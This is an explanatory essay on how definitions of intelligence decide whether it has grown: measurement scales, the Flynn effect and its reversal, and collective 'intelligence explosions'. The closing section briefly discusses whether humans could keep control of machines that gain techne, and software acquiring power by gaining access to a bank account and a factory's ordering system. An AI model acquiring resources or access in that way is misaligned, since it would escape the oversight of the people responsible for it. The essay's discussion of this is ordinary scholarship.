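# How the definition of intelligence decides whether it has grown and whether it will

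## What "intelligence" can mean, and what it takes to say that it has grown

Intelligence, in the ordinary sense, is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people since the early twentieth century, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers try to produce it in machines, but neither field has agreed on a definition. This matters most when people say that intelligence has grown or soon will. Some say that humans became more intelligent over the twentieth century. Others say that AI has reached the human level, or expect an "intelligence explosion", a very fast, self-reinforcing growth far beyond that level. Each of these claims can be true under one definition and false or meaningless under another.

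A modern engineer can build a suspension bridge, which nobody in the Stone Age could have done. If people then had much the same brain as the engineer, so that a Stone Age child raised in a modern city could have become an engineer too, has intelligence grown?

If intelligence means *individual capability*, or what one mind can do by its own cognition with tools, records and helpers held fixed or removed, it has barely grown. Without her computer, reference books and colleagues, the engineer is left with the same natural mental ability as he has. She keeps what she learned at school, so she can still do long division and think about forces, which he cannot, though he can presumably find food and make a blade where she would go hungry. Some particular skills have grown, but the aptitude for learning them has not, on the supposition.

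*Collective knowledge* is the stock of skills, ideas and methods that a group and its records hold, and that no single member has in full. It has undoubtedly grown. The engineer knows only a little of it. She probably cannot smelt the steel for her cables or write the software that checks her loads, so she relies on people who can.

*Problem-solving power* is what a person, group or machine can achieve with all the tools, knowledge and resources available to it. It has grown too, but it can rise or fall without any change in knowledge. An engineer's power, for example, falls if the steel runs out and rises if a rich client turns up.

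### Seventy definitions

The definitions in use cut across these three readings. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers.

The narrowest definition comes from the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in a 1923 magazine article, *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He offered this as a starting point, to be used until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. Test scores already showed some regularities. Adults who repeat a test score about the same, and people who do well on one test tend to do well on another. Children improve until an average age of about 14 while roughly keeping their rank among their peers. Boring explained the agreement between tests by a "common factor", which he compared to power in physics, the work that something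 can do in a given time. He compared special abilities to the machines that put the power to use. Some competent army surgeons had scored low on the army's tests, which Boring explained by saying that they had the skill and knowledge but had taken longer to acquire them.

Under Boring's definition, the bridge is irrelevant. Building bridges is a special ability, and people keep gaining that kind of skill and knowledge through adult life, long after their test performance has levelled off. The Stone Age person also never took a test, so there is no score to compare with the engineer's.

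Most of the psychologists on Legg and Hutter's list describe a capacity of the mind without specifying how to measure it. In a joint statement, 52 experts described a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. H. Woodrow wrote of "the capacity to acquire capacity", and V. A. C. Henmon of "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". The engineer's training made her more intelligent by Henmon's definition, but by Woodrow's it did so only if it made further learning easier for her. A. Anastasi defined intelligence as the combination of abilities that a person needs for survival and advancement within a particular culture. By that definition, a hunter who did well among his own people may be as intelligent as the engineer, and it is not obvious what comparing the two would mean.

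AI researchers tend to define intelligence by success. Legg and Hutter looked for what the definitions on their list had in common and found a property that an agent has as it interacts with its surroundings, that bears on whether it reaches its goals, and that depends on how well it copes with different goals and different surroundings. Their summary is "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Learning and understanding do not appear in it because an agent needs them anyway in order to succeed so widely. (They also gave the idea a mathematical form, which *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes as a single-number measure of performance in decision making.)

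The problem with this definition is the word "agent". *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, a chapter of an e-book on AI, illustrates this with a gift of ten billion dollars from Bill Gates. Whoever gets the money can achieve far more goals in far more environments, yet hardly anyone would call them more intelligent for it. The chapter proposes dividing what an agent achieves by the resources it uses, which makes intelligence a kind of efficiency. It is then no longer clear that the engineer is more intelligent than a man who feeds a family with a few stones and a stick, because her bridge is an enormous achievement but also took an enormous amount of steel, fuel and other people's labour.

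### What a claim of growth has to settle

Anyone who says that intelligence has grown has therefore made four decisions, whether or not they mention them.

- A) The system boundary, meaning what counts as part of the intelligent thing. It may be a brain, a person with tools, a firm, an AI model, or a model together with the software around it. The ten billion dollars raise the intelligence of a person-with-bank-account and leave the person where they were.
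- B) The ability. Speed on test items, ease of learning, knowledge possessed and success at one's goals can all move separately. Boring's surgeons were slow by one of these standards and good by another.
- C) The scale, which decides whether the numbers allow only "more" or also "this much more" and "twice as much".
- D) The comparison group. A modern IQ score shows how far a person stands from the average of a reference group, with that average set at 100. It can show growth in a population only against the results of some other group, such as an earlier generation.

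Confusion about the comparison group caused a small public panic in Boring's day. Army psychologists had reported that the average "mental age" of Americans was about 14, and people exclaimed that they were a nation of fourteen-year-olds. Boring answered that, by the same reasoning, they were a nation of twenty-year-olds in height. The figure marked the age at which improvement on the tests stops. Earlier and less adequate studies had suggested 16, but the lower figure reflected a new estimate rather than a change in anyone's intelligence. It would have been bad news only if there were reason to think that other nations reached 16, and there was none.

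### Rankings, steps and ratios

In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether human sensation can be measured, without coming much closer to agreement. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) thought that the members were arguing about the meaning of the word "measurement". He proposed classifying scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information in them. Apart from scales whose numbers serve only as names, like those on football shirts, he described three kinds, all of which temperature can illustrate.

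Someone who dips a hand into three bowls of water can rank them as cold, lukewarm and hot. This ranking is an *ordinal* scale. The bowls could be labelled 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 10 and 500, because any labels that keep the order carry the same information.

A Celsius thermometer gives an *interval* scale, on which differences are meaningful as well. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps remain equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But the zero is a convention, so ratios are not meaningful. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the same objects are at 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of about 1.6.

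Ratios are meaningful only on a scale whose zero is not arbitrary, which is called a *ratio* scale. The Kelvin scale is one. The two objects measure about 333 and 303 on it, so the hotter one is about a tenth hotter than the other.

Stevens put intelligence among the things that psychologists usefully assess "on ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales", and he saw no need to say what zero intelligence would be. Most uses of a test don't require a zero, but saying "twice as intelligent" does. An IQ of 140 is double an IQ of 70 only arithmetically, because 100 is just a label for the average and no point on the scale represents zero intelligence.

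"Exponential growth" asks for nearly as much. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Take a system that does better each year on some test that only ranks, and let three people number the results:

| Year | First numbering | Second numbering | Third numbering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

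The system's score doubles every year in the first column, rises steadily in the second, and rises more slowly each year in the third. All three columns put the years in the same order, so if the test established only that order, no column is more correct than another, and the shape of the curve comes from the choice of numbers.

If the first column is right, an interval scale rules out the second and third. It still allows the zero to be moved, for example by adding 100, which changes the first column to 101, 102, 104, 108. The yearly gains are still 1, 2 and 4, so it is still true that growth is speeding up, but no longer true that the values double every year.

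### Is there an amount to measure?

All this assumes that intelligence can be measured on a scale. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay by Mike Brock (2 December 2026, in his newsletter Notes from the Circus), argues that nobody has justified that assumption, and that one can see this without defining intelligence. Its main target is a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that an AI model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On that account, every tenfold increase in resources adds one equal step of intelligence. If the remark is a finding, somebody must have a way to measure those steps without looking at the resources. If it is a definition, a developer who wastes half the computing power has built a more intelligent model than a rival who gets the same results without the waste.

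Brock takes his criterion from the psychologist Joel Michell. An attribute is a quantity, like length or mass but unlike nationality, if its instances can be ordered and also add up, so that one amount consists of smaller amounts. Whether an attribute has this structure is a scientific question, and Michell charged that psychologists skipped it and went straight to building instruments that produce numbers. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), the journalist Walter Lippmann had already warned that the numbers make it easy to mistake an intelligence test for an instrument like a foot rule or a pair of scales. The philosopher Tim Crane also criticizes the idea of intelligence in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Alex Arnold (2026).

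The best evidence on the other side is a pattern that Charles Spearman noticed in 1904. Children who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and the statistical factor that accounts for these correlations is called *g*, for general factor. Brock accepts the pattern but denies that it shows an amount of something inside each child. He cites a 2006 model by Han van der Maas and colleagues in which separate mental processes help one another develop. A child who gets better at one then tends to get better at the rest, so the scores correlate even though there is no underlying general quantity. Brock's argument doesn't require this model to be true, only that the correlations fit both explanations.

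An attribute does not have to add up to be measurable. Physicists measure temperature, although combining two cups of water at 30 °C does not produce water at 60 °C. Stevens said that physical addition is not necessarily the basis of all measurement, though philosophers and psychologists still dispute whether mental attributes are measurable. Brock's own example of a mere ranking, the Mohs scale, also partly undermines his case. The scale orders minerals by which of them scratches which, yet he remarks that corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, one place below it, and that diamond, one place above corundum, is about four times as hard as corundum. Those multiples cannot come from the scratch test, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* names several other methods that put hardness on ratio scales. So an attribute that people can only rank at one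 time may later turn out to have amounts. This is not evidence that intelligence will, but it means that Brock's argument supports the claim that "nobody has earned the assumption" rather than the stronger claim in his essay's title.

The other reply is that a measure can be useful without capturing the whole of a thing or being the only way to measure it. Gross domestic product is an example from Brock's own newsletter. *The Map and the Landscape* grants that GDP "does useful work" in giving a broad picture of economic activity, and objects only when people treat it as an answer to whether anyone is living well. Test scores can be useful in the same way. Stevens conceded that, strictly speaking, averages should not be used on ordinal scales, but he declined to ban them because they often lead to fruitful results. The averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal,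 so conclusions drawn from them should be cautious.

This reply defends claims such as "this system now does better on these tasks than last year's", and it defends measurements of countable things, such as minutes saved or errors per thousand. It does not defend Altman's remark, which relies on a single scale for toddlers, engineers and language models. The usefulness of several partial measures is no reason to think that they all measure one quantity. Brock asks for much the same restraint in an earlier essay, *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026). He writes that people who warn that a smarter machine would stand to humans as humans stand to gorillas should identify what the machine can accomplish and explain how that becomes power over people who may oppose it.

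### Taking the word away

One way to find out whether two people disagree about more than a word is to have them talk without using it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) adapted this method from a party game in *Taboo Your Words*. In his example, one man says that a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound, and another says that it does not. Without the word "sound", the first would say that the tree causes vibrations in the air and the second that nobody has an experience of hearing it, and neither would deny the other's claim. The method can also reveal disagreement between people who seem to agree. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would say that artificial intelligence would arrive within thirty years, but that they might well disagree once they had to describe what they expected to see.

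The philosopher David Chalmers (2011) states the procedure more carefully in *Verbal Disputes*. He calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what an expression means. To check, the parties stop using the expression and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If there is one, they should argue about that, and if there is none, the dispute was very probably about the word.

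Suppose a historian says that intelligence has grown since the Stone Age and an anatomist denies it. If they are barred from using "intelligence", "clever" and "smart", they may find that they agree on the facts: the brain has not changed much, but people have more methods at their disposal and can build more. In that case they disagreed only about a word. But suppose the historian also thinks schooling makes people better at solving unfamiliar abstract problems without a book or helper, while the anatomist thinks it only adds to what they remember. Then they still disagree, and test results could bear on the question. The original sentence is the same in both cases. As Chalmers stresses, whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal depends on who is disputing it and what else they agree on.

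Chalmers has a shortcut for disputes of the form "What is X?". Each side's definition gets its own label, say intelligence-1 for individual capability and intelligence-2 for problem-solving power, and one asks whether the parties disagree about anything that involves either. A party may insist that intelligence-2 is what intelligence *really* is. But once everyone agrees about the properties of both, Chalmers finds it hard to see what is left to dispute except how people use the word.

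The substitute may need replacing too. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* suggests "problem-solving ability" as one replacement, but the historian and the anatomist could both use that phrase and still mean different things, because it does not specify whether the engineer has her computer with her. Chalmers advises repeating the procedure on the new expression.

Sometimes the word itself has consequences, as in laws and contracts. According to documents that The Information reported and Brock cites, a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft treated "artificial general intelligence" as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Two lawyers could agree on every fact about those systems and still disagree about whether the term applies to them.

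There are still reasons to prefer one definition to another. Yudkowsky argued the same month, in *Where to Draw the Boundary?*, that definitions can be wrong because they can "fail to carve reality at the joints". Chalmers uses an example from *Moby-Dick*, in which Ishmael calls the whale a fish while granting that it has lungs and warm blood. Ishmael has the facts about whales right, but a sailor who knew only that the whale was a "fish" would not expect it to come up for air, as he would if he classed it as a mammal. Instead of asking what intelligence is, Chalmers would ask what we want the concept to do, which is often to explain something, and then see which candidate can do it.

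On that test, the definitions are useful for different purposes. Individual capability might explain why two pupils with the same teacher and books learn at different speeds. If the brains are equal, it cannot explain the bridge, but collective knowledge explains much of it, though not the difference between the pupils. Boring's definition is useful because it predicts how someone who has taken one test will do on the next, though it would have misjudged the surgeons. Legg and Hutter doubted that any definition could be the objectively correct one, but they thought some were clearly more concise, precise and general than others. A definition based on earnings does badly on nearly all these counts. Brock describes a translator whose rates fall when machine translation arrives. She can translate exactly what she could before, but anyone who judged her ability by her income would predict that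 she could not.

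## The Flynn effect: did people become more intelligent in the twentieth century?

Average IQ scores rose through most of the twentieth century in almost every country with data, typically by about three points per decade. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect after James Flynn (1934–2020), a political scientist in New Zealand who documented it in the 1980s. People take IQ tests alone, without books, calculators or helpers, so the natural interpretation is that individual capability rose, contrary to what the comparison of the engineer with the Stone Age child assumed.

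Hardly anyone disputes that the scores rose, but people disagree about what rose with them, much as the historian and the anatomist disagree. Either people became better at solving unfamiliar abstract problems by themselves, or they only had more knowledge to recall, or the tests became easier for some other reason.

### How an IQ score hides growth

A test-taker's *raw score* is usually the number of correct answers. It means little by itself, because the questions may be easy or hard. So before selling a test, the publisher gives it to a *norming sample*, a large group chosen to resemble the population. The publisher then calculates the average score and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The average raw score becomes an IQ of 100, and each standard deviation above or below it counts for 15 points. About two-thirds of people then fall between 85 and 115,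 and about 2 percent score above 130.

Suppose a publisher norms a test of 60 puzzles in 1950, and the sample solves 30 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. In 1980 it gives the same puzzles to a new sample, which solves 36 on average with the same spread. (The numbers are invented, but they match a rise of three points per decade.)

| Puzzles solved | IQ on the 1950 norms | IQ on the 1980 norms |
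|---|---|---|
| 12 | 73 | 64 |
| 30 | 100 | 91 |
| 36 | 109 | 100 |
| 40 | 115 | 106 |

Someone who solves 40 puzzles has an IQ of 115 by the earlier norms and 106 by the 1980 norms. The average IQ is 100 in both years, although the average person in 1980 solves six more puzzles, so IQs alone show no growth.

This is also a practical problem. The test publisher Pearson warns its Dutch customers that a person may score lower on a newer edition of a test while functioning at the same level. Diagnostic rules for intellectual disability have usually set an IQ limit of about 70 and also required difficulties in everyday life. Someone who solves 12 puzzles scores above that limit on the old norms and below it on the new ones.

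### The size of the rise

Researchers can show the growth in two ways. They can give the same people an old test and a new one, and see how much better they do against the old norms. Or they can give an unchanged test to comparable groups many years apart.

For his 1984 paper, *The Mean IQ of Americans*, Flynn collected 73 studies in which people had taken two tests with norms from different years. He calculated that Americans had gained 13.8 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, nearly one standard deviation. The design is weak because it depends on both norming samples being representative. If the earlier sample was less able than the population it stood for, people will score higher on the older test even if the population hasn't improved.

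Military records avoid that problem. In *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, Flynn recalls receiving "a bombshell" in November 1984, data from a Dutch researcher that showed enormous gains among Dutch men in a single generation. The Dutch army had given nearly all young men the same 40 items from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which the test-taker chooses the missing piece of a grid of patterns. Between 1952 and 1982 the average rose by about 20 points. The comparison used raw scores, and because nearly all young men took the test, a badly chosen sample could not have produced the gain. Flynn's 1987 paper reported gains of 5 to 25 points in a generation across 14 countries, including the Netherlands.

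Later researchers pooled far more data. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* by Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), the largest meta-analysis, combined 271 samples of almost 4 million people from 31 countries, tested between 1909 and 2013. Full-scale IQ, which combines all parts of a test, rose by 2.8 points per decade, or about 29 points over the whole period. A smaller meta-analysis by Trahan and colleagues (2014), summarised in Simply Psychology's *The Flynn Effect*, used only studies in which people had taken two tests with different norms. Its estimate of the gain was 2.31 points per decade.

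Pietschnig and Voracek found that scores rose by 0.41 points a year on *fluid* tests and 0.21 on *crystallised* ones. Fluid tests, such as the matrices, ask people to solve new problems on the spot, while crystallised tests, such as vocabulary, draw on what they have already learned. This result is surprising, because one would expect a century of expanding schools and cheap print to have raised crystallised scores most. Adults also gained more than children. Outside the industrial countries, *IQ on the Rise* reports that children tested in Embu, a rural area of Kenya, scored higher in 1998 than those tested in 1984, with the largest gain again on Raven's matrices.

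### Flynn's paradox

If the average rose by 29 points between 1909 and 2013, the average person of 1909 would score 71 on the norms of 2013, and nearly half of the 1909 population would score below 70. On fluid tests alone, their average would be below 60. The psychologist Ulric Neisser, quoted in Wikipedia's *Flynn effect*, made the same calculation for American children of 1932. He found that they would average 80 on the norms of 1997 and that nearly a quarter of them would count as "deficient".

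Flynn thought this absurd, and in *What Is Intelligence?* (2007) he used baseball to explain why. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had described a man with an IQ of about 75 who often went to baseball games but was vague about the rules. If the scores mean the same thing in every period, a large part of the American public in 1900 could not have understood baseball.

If the average Dutch IQ score rose by 20 points between 1952 and 1982, about a quarter of young Dutch men in 1982 would have scored above 130 on the 1952 norms, compared with 2 percent in 1952. Flynn wrote in 1987 that the Netherlands should have been enjoying a cultural renaissance too great to overlook, but nobody had reported one.

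In *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, Flynn wrote that either today's children are far brighter than their parents, or IQ tests are, at least sometimes, poor measures of intelligence. The argument depends on a hidden premise, that a score of 65 means the same thing whenever someone gets it. Someone who scores 65 today usually also struggles with money, forms and timetables, but a farmer with the same score in 1909 may never have seen a puzzle made of abstract shapes. The argument's absurd conclusion is a reason to doubt the premise, which psychologists have found two ways to test.

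### Did the general factor rise?

The first test concerns *g*, the general factor in mental test scores. Each subtest of an IQ test has a *g loading*, which measures how closely its scores follow g. Vocabulary usually has a high loading, and timed symbol copying has a lower one. If g had risen, scores should have risen most on the subtests with high loadings. Researchers therefore calculate the correlation between the subtests' g loadings and their score gains.

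In *The secular rise in IQs in the Netherlands*, te Nijenhuis and van der Flier found small to modest negative correlations between subtests' g loadings and their score gains in two batteries of Dutch school tests. They then pooled such studies in *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (2013). Armstrong and Woodley (2014) report that the correlation across more than 17,000 people was −0.38, meaning that subtests more closely related to g tended to gain less.

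According to *What Is Intelligence?*, American children gained about 24 points between 1947 and 2002 on the Wechsler test's Similarities subtest, which asks what two things have in common. They gained only two to four points each on Vocabulary, Arithmetic and Information. All four subtests are good measures of g at any one time, but a general improvement could hardly have raised one of them so much and the other three so little.

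However, this method is imprecise. A test battery may have only ten or so subtests, so the correlation is calculated from few points, and a correlation of −0.38 leaves most of the variation in gains unexplained. A small rise in g would also be hard to detect if special skills improved much more. *To g or Not to g?*, an analysis of children aged 7 to 15 in the Louisville Twin Study, found gains in general cognitive ability and on both fluid and crystallised subtests. The fluid gains were clearly larger, slightly larger or smaller than the crystallised gains, depending on the statistical comparison. So the claim that g did not rise at all goes beyond the evidence. But the correlations are fairly strong evidence that a rise in g does not account for most of the thirty points.

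Armstrong and Woodley infer from the negative correlation that the causes of the Flynn effect are largely environmental, because subtests with higher g loadings also tend to be more heritable. Few people on any side would disagree with that conclusion, since a population's genes can't change enough in two generations to produce gains of this size.

### When a question becomes easier

The second, stricter test is whether an IQ test is *measurement invariant*, meaning that people with the same underlying ability get the same expected score whatever their generation. A vocabulary test that includes the word "orbit" can illustrate this.

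1. The test cannot observe verbal ability directly. It infers the ability from the answers, on the assumption that people with more of it know more of the words.
2. In 1950, suppose that 40 percent of people with average verbal ability can explain "orbit".
3. By 1980, satellites have been in the news for over twenty years. Researchers pick out people who do exactly as well on the *other* words as the average person of 1950 did, and 80 percent of them can explain "orbit".
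4. The word has therefore become easier for people of the same ability, and the item is not invariant.
5. If five of the forty words on the test have changed like this, the average person gains two words. With a standard deviation of five words, that is six IQ points, or two decades of the Flynn effect, with no change in verbal ability.

Words can also become less familiar over time. A test that still asks about parts of a horse's harness will make later generations look worse than they are.

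The same check works for whole subtests. The statistical model behind it treats each subtest score as

*score = starting level + loading × ability + chance*

and invariance requires the starting level and the loading to stay the same between generations. If they do, only a change in ability can change the average scores, and every subtest must move in proportion to its loading. Suppose that two subtests of the same ability have loadings of 0.8 and 0.4. A rise of 10 in the ability raises the averages by 8 and 4. If they have actually risen by 3 and 12, the first implies that ability rose by less than 4 and the second that it rose by 30. No single figure fits both, so something other than ability has moved at least one of them.

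In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to five intelligence tests that different generations had taken. They concluded that the gains were not simply increases in the abilities that the tests were meant to measure. Those abilities may still have grown somewhat, but a higher average score does not by itself show a gain in intelligence. Beaujean (2014) makes the same point about the American Wechsler scales. Until researchers have examined the test itself, a difference in averages is only provisional evidence of the size and nature of the Flynn effect.

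The tests are still useful for comparing people who took them at about the same time. In the example, everyone in 1980 had heard about the satellites, so knowing "orbit" gave nobody an advantage over classmates. Graham (2001) notes that the Flynn effect is little evidence about a test's validity within one generation, a distinction Flynn himself drew.

### Habits of thought and other causes

Flynn's own explanation starts from the tests on which scores rose most, the matrices and Similarities. On these tests, people earn points for classifying things and for reasoning about shapes or categories that have no practical use. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a person today answers that both are mammals. Flynn supposed that an American in 1900 would have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, which is true and shows a good understanding of dogs but earns few points.

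Flynn found support in interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria held with peasants in Central Asia in the 1930s. Luria told them that Germany had no camels and that a certain city was in Germany, then asked whether that city had camels. Some declined to answer because they had never been there, and others reasoned that a large city ought to have camels. They could reason about things they knew, but they saw no point in drawing conclusions from a premise that a stranger had given them. In Flynn's phrase, people in industrial societies have since put on "scientific spectacles". They take classification and hypothetical reasoning for granted because school, office work and much of their leisure require them.

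This explanation resolves the paradox without implying that our great-grandparents were intellectually disabled. They could run a farm or follow a ball game, but they had not formed the habits of thought needed to score well on the tests. It is harder to say what would refute the explanation. Nobody tested the peasants of 1900 on both hypothetical reasoning and matrices, so it rests on Luria's conversations in a very different society and on its good fit with the subtests where scores rose.

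Schooling has the best direct evidence among the rival causes. When Norway extended compulsory education from seven years to nine, municipalities made the change at different times, so Brinch and Galloway (2012) could compare men of the same age under different rules. Each additional year of school raised IQ at about age 19 by 3.7 points. A meta-analysis by Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) found gains of one to five points per year. By the end of the century people stayed at school several years longer, so schooling could explain a good part of the rise. But scores in arithmetic and vocabulary, which schools teach deliberately, rose least in the American data. Schooling fits this pattern better if it raises scores mainly by giving practice in handling problems for their own sake. In that case it is more a mechanism for Flynn's explanation than a rival to it.

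Better nutrition and health care could have improved brains directly, much as they made people taller. *Changing intelligence test performance*, a University of Vienna press release on the 2015 meta-analysis, reports smaller gains in Europe during the Second World War. Worse nutrition and health care could explain this, but so could closed schools. The Dutch famine of 1944–45 is a more specific test. Stein and colleagues (1972) found that men whose mothers had starved during pregnancy did as well on intelligence tests at 19 as other conscripts. This is evidence against a lasting effect from one short famine before birth, but it doesn't rule out an effect from years of poor food in childhood.

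People also became used to tests. Someone who takes a matrix test twice does better the second time, having learned what kinds of rules the puzzles follow, and Armstrong and Woodley argue that the Flynn effect resembles these practice gains. If so, scores could have risen without any change in people's ability to reason about other things. But practice usually adds a few points, and the Dutch conscripts gained twenty, so familiarity with tests probably explains a modest share of their gain. A lifetime of using diagrams, maps and board games might explain more, but that explanation is hard to distinguish from Flynn's.

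Twin studies posed a further problem for every environmental explanation. They suggested that differences in IQ are mostly genetic, so an environment would have had to be improbably good to add 20 points. Dickens and Flynn (2001) answered that abilities and surroundings reinforce each other. A child whose genes make him slightly better at basketball plays more, gets better coaching and ends up much better, and the whole advantage looks genetic in twin studies. If television then makes basketball popular, everyone plays more and faces better opponents, so a small outside change raises the skill of the entire population. In this model, a trait can be highly heritable within a generation and still change greatly between generations.

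### The reversal

In several countries the rise has slowed, stopped or reversed. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) studied the conscription test scores of some 730,000 Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose until the birth years of the mid-1970s and then fell. The researchers found the same rise, turning point and fall when they compared brothers, who have the same parents. Immigration and less able parents having more children, which some people had blamed for such declines, therefore could not explain the pattern. Bratsberg and Rogeberg concluded that the environment had caused both the rise and the decline.

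The American evidence is weaker. Dworak and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of nearly 400,000 adults who took a free online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell for verbal reasoning, matrices, and letter and number series, but rose for mentally rotating shapes. The participants had found the website themselves, so changes in who visited it or how hard they tried may explain part of the change in scores. Dworak and colleagues also warned against reading such changes as changes in intelligence. According to *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, their point about the earlier rise is that later generations do better on similar tests but are not therefore "smarter" in practice.

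*Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, published in 2024, met the stricter standard. It found that students' scores on tests of fluid intelligence had fallen over the decade and that the tests had kept measuring the same thing. In that respect, this decline is better established as a change in ability than the older gains that Wicherts and colleagues examined. Its cause is uncertain, since the decade includes the pandemic's school closures.

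Results elsewhere are mixed. In four German-speaking samples that took Raven's matrices between 2001 and 2024, scores did not rise in the first ten years but rose after that. *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?* pooled the results of 21,291 people on a test of concentration and found that performance improved between 1990 and 2021. A 2025 study of Austrian pilots and air traffic controllers, *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, mentions the possibility that nutrition, medical care and similar factors have already produced most of the gains they can. That would explain why gains stop, but not why scores would fall in a population that is as well fed as before. A real decline needs another cause, and nobody has identified one that fits all the countries.

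### What grew

If intelligence is the test score, as in Boring's definition, it rose by about two standard deviations in a century and has lately fallen in Norway and some other places. But this definition requires choosing a test. People became much more intelligent as measured by the matrices, but American children hardly did as measured by the vocabulary and arithmetic subtests. Boring could overlook this in 1923 because different tests ranked people in much the same way, but scores on those tests rose by very different amounts across generations.

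Nobody has shown a large rise in g, and it may not even be clear what one would be. Researchers identify g from the differences between people who take the same tests at the same time. If everyone improved equally, the correlations that define g would not change. To show that the average level of g has changed, researchers need tests that work the same way in both generations, and the tests people took often did not.

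Skill at abstract reasoning probably did grow. The Dutch conscripts of 1982 solved puzzles that their fathers could not, with only a pencil. That is a gain in individual capability by the definition used here, so the historian would be right about this much. It need not be a gain in native aptitude, because a child born in 1909 would presumably have picked up the same habits of thinking in categories and hypotheses if brought up in 1980. If those habits also make it easier to learn algebra or programming, they are more than a trick for passing tests, and people also became more intelligent by Woodrow's definition, the capacity to acquire capacity.

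IQ scores are very little help in judging whether practical problem-solving has improved. People now achieve far more than in 1909, but mostly with tools and shared knowledge that they can't use in an IQ test. We could tell whether they have become better at solving practical problems without such help only if someone had given each generation the same tasks, such as repairing a pump, planning a winter's food or settling a quarrel between neighbours. No army kept records of that, and it isn't obvious that the conscripts of 1982 would have done better than their grandfathers.

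## From foragers to industrial societies: is more shared knowledge more intelligence?

Some researchers count tools and shared knowledge, which IQ tests exclude, as part of intelligence. By that standard intelligence has been growing for tens of thousands of years, and humans have already been through several intelligence explosions.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes three earlier intelligence explosions. It uses the term to mean the emergence of a new unit of thought made up of many individuals, rather than an improvement in anyone's brain. The first was life in primate groups, since the paper holds that primate intelligence grew with the size of the group and not with the difficulty of the habitat. The second was language, which let people build on what earlier generations had learned without rediscovering it all, a process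 anthropologists call *cumulative culture*. The third was writing, law and bureaucracy, which allowed institutions to coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. The paper argues that AI continues the sequence because language models learn from the accumulated record of human communication.

This meaning of "explosion" does not require speed. *A World of Views* (2014) uses the milder phrase "intelligence expansion", which covers both sudden and gradual growth, and links this expansion to farming and settlement. The phrase fits the history better, because primate groups and brains grew over millions of years and farming took thousands of years to spread.

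Evans and colleagues give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept accounts of grain without understanding what they did for the wider economy. They conclude that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". His ignorance doesn't establish that, just as people's ignorance of digestion doesn't show that their stomachs are more intelligent than they are. The claim depends on what the system could do. With hundreds of entries on clay tablets, officials could work out whether the stores would last until the harvest, which no scribe could have done from memory. So for this problem the system had more problem-solving power than he did. But if a flood ruined the granary, the scribe or someone like him would have to think of a response, and the tablets would not help.

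### Intelligence and techne

Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish *intelligence* from *techne*, where Evans and colleagues use one word for both. Intelligence is an individual's cognitive capacity. Techne, a Greek word for craft, is a more general ability to solve problems, for instance by using technological artefacts. They hold that human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while human techne has improved considerably.

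The two papers disagree about the past, including whether the scribe's system was superior, mostly because they use the word "intelligence" differently. Neither attributes the achievements of Sumer to better brains, and neither denies that writing and institutions let people do more.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives a reason to prefer the wider usage. He compares testing an AI model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding her to write anything down. To predict what she will get done at work, we should let her write. But we still need the narrower concept to explain differences between people who have the same tools.

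There is still disagreement about the future. Jebari and Lundborg argue that techne varies more between people than intelligence does, so machines would probably overtake human techne gradually rather than explosively. Their reasoning seems to be that a machine would overtake the least capable people long before the most capable, which would give human organisations time to keep control of it.

The premise is plausible, although the two spreads it compares have no common unit, since IQ points can't be converted into tonnes moved or houses built. A billionaire with a large staff can get thousands of times as much done as a subsistence farmer, and people do not seem to differ that much in what they can do unaided.

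The conclusion follows only with a further premise about how fast a machine gains techne. Suppose the best-equipped person can do 1,000 times as much as the worst-equipped. A machine whose techne doubles every year would make that gain in about ten years, but one whose techne doubles every month would need only about ten months. A machine may also skip much of this growth, because people have already made the tools. Software that gains access to a bank account and a factory's ordering system acquires techne much as the recipient of Gates's ten billion dollars does. But a lot of techne consists of mines, machinery and other people's cooperation, which nobody can copy as fast as software.

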